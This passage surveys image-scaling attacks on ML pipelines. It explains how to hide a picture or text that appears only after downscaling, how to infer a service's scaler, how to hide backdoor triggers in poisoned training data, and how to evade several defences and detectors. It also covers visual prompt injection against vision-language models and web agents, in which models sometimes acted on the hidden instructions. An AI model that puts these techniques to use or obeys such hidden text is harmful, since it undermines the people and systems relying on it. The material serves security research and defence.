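Knowing the preprocessing improved transfer by 5 to 8 points and made the attack more selective, which an attacker needs when one system filters the images that the other reads. But even the images aimed at Claude 3.7 fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as they fooled Claude, so most of Claude's resistance must come from something else. It may depend on how much a target has in common with the surrogates. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, as it was for speech recognizers.

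Hu and colleagues suggest randomizing the preprocessing to keep the pipeline secret. This would obscure the pattern in the counting test, but an attacker could still make adversarial images that work across a range of likely sizes, as Xie and colleagues did.

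## Images that change content when they are shrunk

An attacker who knows how a pipeline shrinks images can choose the entire picture that comes out. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, altered a photograph so that it shows a sheep at 672 × 224 pixels and a wolf after software shrinks it to 224 × 224. Baidu's image-recognition service labelled one such image "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence. The label was correct for the shrunken picture that the classifier received, but a person looking at the original would see a sheep.

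In this *image-scaling attack*, the attacker has a large source image S and a small target image T. They look for the smallest change D to the source that makes the shrunken result match the target:

minimise ‖D‖², subject to |scale(S + D) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel.

The pixel values of S + D must also stay between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The formula contains no classifier, so the attacker only needs to know how the pipeline shrinks images and doesn't need a surrogate model or the target's parameters. Each pixel of the shrunken image is a weighted average of pixels in the original, so finding D is a quadratic programming problem, a standard type that software can solve efficiently.

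The simplest case is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, or 65,536 of 1,048,576 pixels (6.25%). An attacker who sets those pixels to the values in the target image T controls the entire shrunken image, whatever the other pixels contain.

Suppose a block of 16 pixels has a brightness of 200 and the attacker wants it to become a pixel with a brightness of 50 in the shrunk image. Changing the one pixel that the pipeline samples lowers the block's average only to about 191, so a person sees a slightly darker area with fine dots. If the pipeline averaged all 16 pixels instead, the attacker would have to lower the average to 50, and the person would also see a dark area.

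### Pixels that the scaler ignores

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to this uneven use of pixels. A scaling method places a window over the original image, takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it, and moves on to the next position. If β is the scaling ratio (4 in the example) and σ is the width of the window, the share of pixels that the method reads is at most

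(σ / β)²,

when both are the same horizontally and vertically. If the window is narrower than the distance between positions, some pixels fall into the gaps.

The researchers compared three widely used libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow's tf.image keep most windows at a fixed width, while Pillow widens all but one of them as the ratio grows:

| Method | Width in OpenCV and tf.image | Width in Pillow | Most that OpenCV and tf.image can read at β = 4 | Most that Pillow can read at β = 4 |
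|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β | 25% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β | 100% | 100% |
| Area | β | β | 100% | 100% |

Bicubic scaling in OpenCV is less safe than the table suggests, because it gives pixels near the edge of the window very little weight, and at a ratio of 8 it reads no more than 25% of the pixels. Bilinear scaling can also be worse than the table suggests. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that at some whole-number ratios OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling, because each sampling position lands exactly on a pixel. The width of the sheep image shrank by a factor of exactly three, so the scaler probably read one column in three.

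Quiring and colleagues tested whether people notice the attack by showing altered images to 36 participants and asking what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants saw only the source image once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted the hidden picture. The attack could still make Pillow produce the hidden picture, but only by changing so many pixels that it was visible in the full-size image.

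In the library versions of 2019 and 2020, Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default. PyTorch used Pillow's implementation, which gave it good protection against scaling attacks, while Caffe used OpenCV's and TensorFlow used its own.

### Why the attack transfers between models but not between scalers

An image-scaling attack controls the preprocessed image p(x′) and does not target the model f. It should therefore work on every model whose pipeline has the same vulnerable scaler and input size, however different the models are. Changing the scaler or the size can stop it completely. For ordinary adversarial images, however, knowing the target's preprocessing helped Hu and colleagues only a little.

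A small change in output size is enough to break the pattern of altered pixels. Suppose an attacker prepares a 1,024-pixel image for nearest-neighbour scaling to 256 pixels by altering columns 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, and the rows in the same way. The target's pipeline shrinks the image to 224 pixels instead. If it rounds positions down, it reads columns 0, 4, 9, 13, 18, 22 and 27 out of every 32. The attacker altered only the first two of those seven. The same is true of the rows, so 4/49, or about 8%, of the pixels the model receives come from the hidden picture.

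Xiao and colleagues used this sensitivity to infer how commercial services scale images. They made one image with four hidden pictures, each of which appears only when OpenCV shrinks the image to a particular size (201, 202, 203 or 204 pixels a side). With 150 such images, they could test 100 sizes and six scaling methods on a service, using the returned labels to identify the match. They inferred input sizes of 227 pixels a side for Microsoft Azure, 256 for Baidu, and 224 for both Aliyun and Tencent. Aliyun and Tencent also seemed to use the same bilinear method, so an image made for one should work on the other.

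With these settings, the researchers hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for all of them. Azure returns several tags per image, and it tagged more than 60% of the photographs "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

Other preprocessing steps can disrupt the attack. Cropping before scaling shifts the positions that the scaler reads, and blurring mixes the altered pixels with their neighbours. An attacker can often compensate for such a step, but only after learning about it.

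### Scaling that reads every pixel

Area scaling removes the cause of the problem by averaging all the pixels in a block with equal weight. Quiring and colleagues tried to defeat area scaling with two new attacks, one that changes every pixel a little and one that changes as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target after shrinking, but they overwrote so much of the source that the attack was obvious in every image. The second attack typically had to change about half of the pixels. Even choosing the source that best suited each target did not hide the attack.

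The protection from area scaling is hard to get around because it averages out fine detail, roughly as happens when a person steps back from a picture. A hidden picture that remains after the averaging will usually be visible to the person too.

Area scaling has a drawback, however. The altered pixels still count towards the average, so an attack leaves traces in the shrunken image, and the classifier does not always return the label of the source. To repair the image first, the researchers designed two filters that replace each pixel the scaler is about to read. One uses the median of the surrounding pixels and the other a randomly chosen neighbour. Both stopped every standard attack:

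| Filter | Attacked images given the source's label | Ordinary images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

The random filter is faster than the median filter, but both took far less time than the classifier. An attacker who knew about the median filter began to defeat it only when allowed to change more than about 40% of the pixels around each pixel used in scaling, and changing 20% already left clear traces. In August 2020, one of the researchers said that nobody had yet reported a real attack, according to their university (TU Braunschweig, 2020).

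### Detecting altered images

Robust scaling blocks an attack without revealing that anyone attempted it, which is a problem for someone checking training images. Reconstructing pixels can also degrade the picture, according to *Decamouflage*, a 2020 paper that presents a detection framework. Xiao and colleagues had suggested comparing the range of brightness in an image with that of its shrunken version. The similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary sheep photograph and 0.50 for the one with the hidden wolf.

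That comparison works poorly when the attacker changes only a small area. Quiring and Rieck (2020) studied backdoors in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*. A model with a backdoor has learned from altered training images to give a chosen label whenever a small mark is present. Quiring and Rieck used image scaling to hide the mark, a black square, in the full-size images, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Both detectors that Xiao and colleagues had proposed missed the attack.

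Quiring, Müller and Rieck then tested 19 detection methods, including several of their own. The best ones look for regularity. The scaler reads pixels at fixed intervals, so the attacker has to alter pixels at fixed intervals too, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. When the attack replaced the whole picture, a detector that checked those places was right 100% of the time. An older detector that counted peaks anywhere was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because ordinary photographs also have peaks.

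The best single method reached 90% when only a small square was hidden in the image. An attacker who knew about the frequency detectors could evade them, but methods that compare the pixels with a repaired copy of the image still worked. The researchers therefore recommend using both kinds.

### When the classifier is attacked too

All these defences are designed for attackers who want to hide a complete picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the scaler to hide the faint noise of an ordinary adversarial example, and found that four of five defences did not fully prevent this. Resizing can help an attacker who takes it into account, even though it hinders query attacks that ignore it.

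HopSkipJump, limited to 20,000 queries per image and a fixed amount of change adjusted for image size, fooled the bare classifier 53% of the time. With an unprotected scaler in front of the classifier, a version adapted to the scaler succeeded 90% of the time. Adding the median filter lowered the rate to 67%, so the defended system was still easier to fool than the classifier alone. A version not adapted to the filter succeeded only 34% of the time, so testing that version alone could easily have made the defence look successful.

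The median filter resists large changes because an attacker has to move about half of the neighbouring pixels to a very different value. Adversarial noise only needs to shift the result slightly, so the attacker has to change fewer pixels. The three detectors tested similarly failed because there was no second picture to find.

Only the random filter withstood the attacks. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window equal weight, so no pixel gives the attacker a special advantage. It does not make the classifier itself robust to ordinary adversarial examples.

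### Hidden text and vision-language models

The hidden content can be an instruction if the model reads text in images. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% for scaling attacks that adapt to the target, compared with 32.1% for fixed ones. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed and less alarming account.

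They tested 300 images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it in a smaller version. The average success rate depended heavily on the smaller size:

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
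| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The researchers shrank the images themselves, so the first row does not mean that these services normally reduce pictures to 64 pixels. Hu and colleagues estimated 512 pixels for GPT-4o. The danger is greatest in systems that shrink images to very small thumbnails before a model reads them. The study tested only whether the models reported the text, not whether people could see it at full size.

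The models usually did not act on the hidden text they read. When the images appeared on web pages, Gemini reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and GPT-4o in 30%, but they took a harmful action in only about 4%. The baseline rates were about 2%, and the difference amounted to a few cases.

Area scaling, blurring, JPEG compression and two other generic filters left the success rate between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without them. This is consistent with the earlier results for area scaling, because the text here probably lies in broad patterns of light and dark that survive averaging, rather than in a few pixels that the scaler samples.

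Comparing several sizes of each image worked better. The researchers' detector, ScaleGuard, rejects an image if text appears consistently in small versions but not in the large one. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. It must also examine ten versions of every image.

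The success rates depend on how strictly success is defined. When a second judge required an exact match with the hidden text, the rate without a defence was 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and ScaleGuard lowered it to 5.7%.

### Details that disappear

Using every pixel when shrinking an image makes it hard to hide a picture that appears only afterwards, but detail is still lost, because a 256 × 256 image cannot hold everything in a 1,024 × 1,024 one. Area scaling by a factor of two averages neighbouring pixels, so values of 120 and 80 become 100, the same result as for two pixels of 100. One-pixel-wide stripes that alternate between 120 and 80 therefore become uniform grey.

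Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used shrinking to make pairs of images that look different to a person but are bit-for-bit identical when they reach a vision-language model. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second two. This is exact invariance, p(x₀) = p(x₁), but the correct answers differ. If the model answers "three" with probability q and "two" otherwise, it is right with probability q on the first image and 1 − q on the second, so its average accuracy is exactly one half. Asking it to look again or reason for longer cannot raise this average.

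The researchers built 45 pairs for three models, and all of them passed the check for identical input, while none of 147 control attempts did. Of 20 preprocessing configurations with bicubic scaling, their method could produce such pairs for 17, all of which had whole-number scaling ratios. They proved that it could not do so for the other three. Switching to area scaling would not solve the problem, because it also allows exact matches at whole-number ratios.

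Such matches are unlikely to occur often by accident. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to suitable dimensions and obtained 48 pairs, but the marks were clearly legible in only eight. When a lost detail matters, the model needs new visual information, such as a higher-resolution crop of the original.
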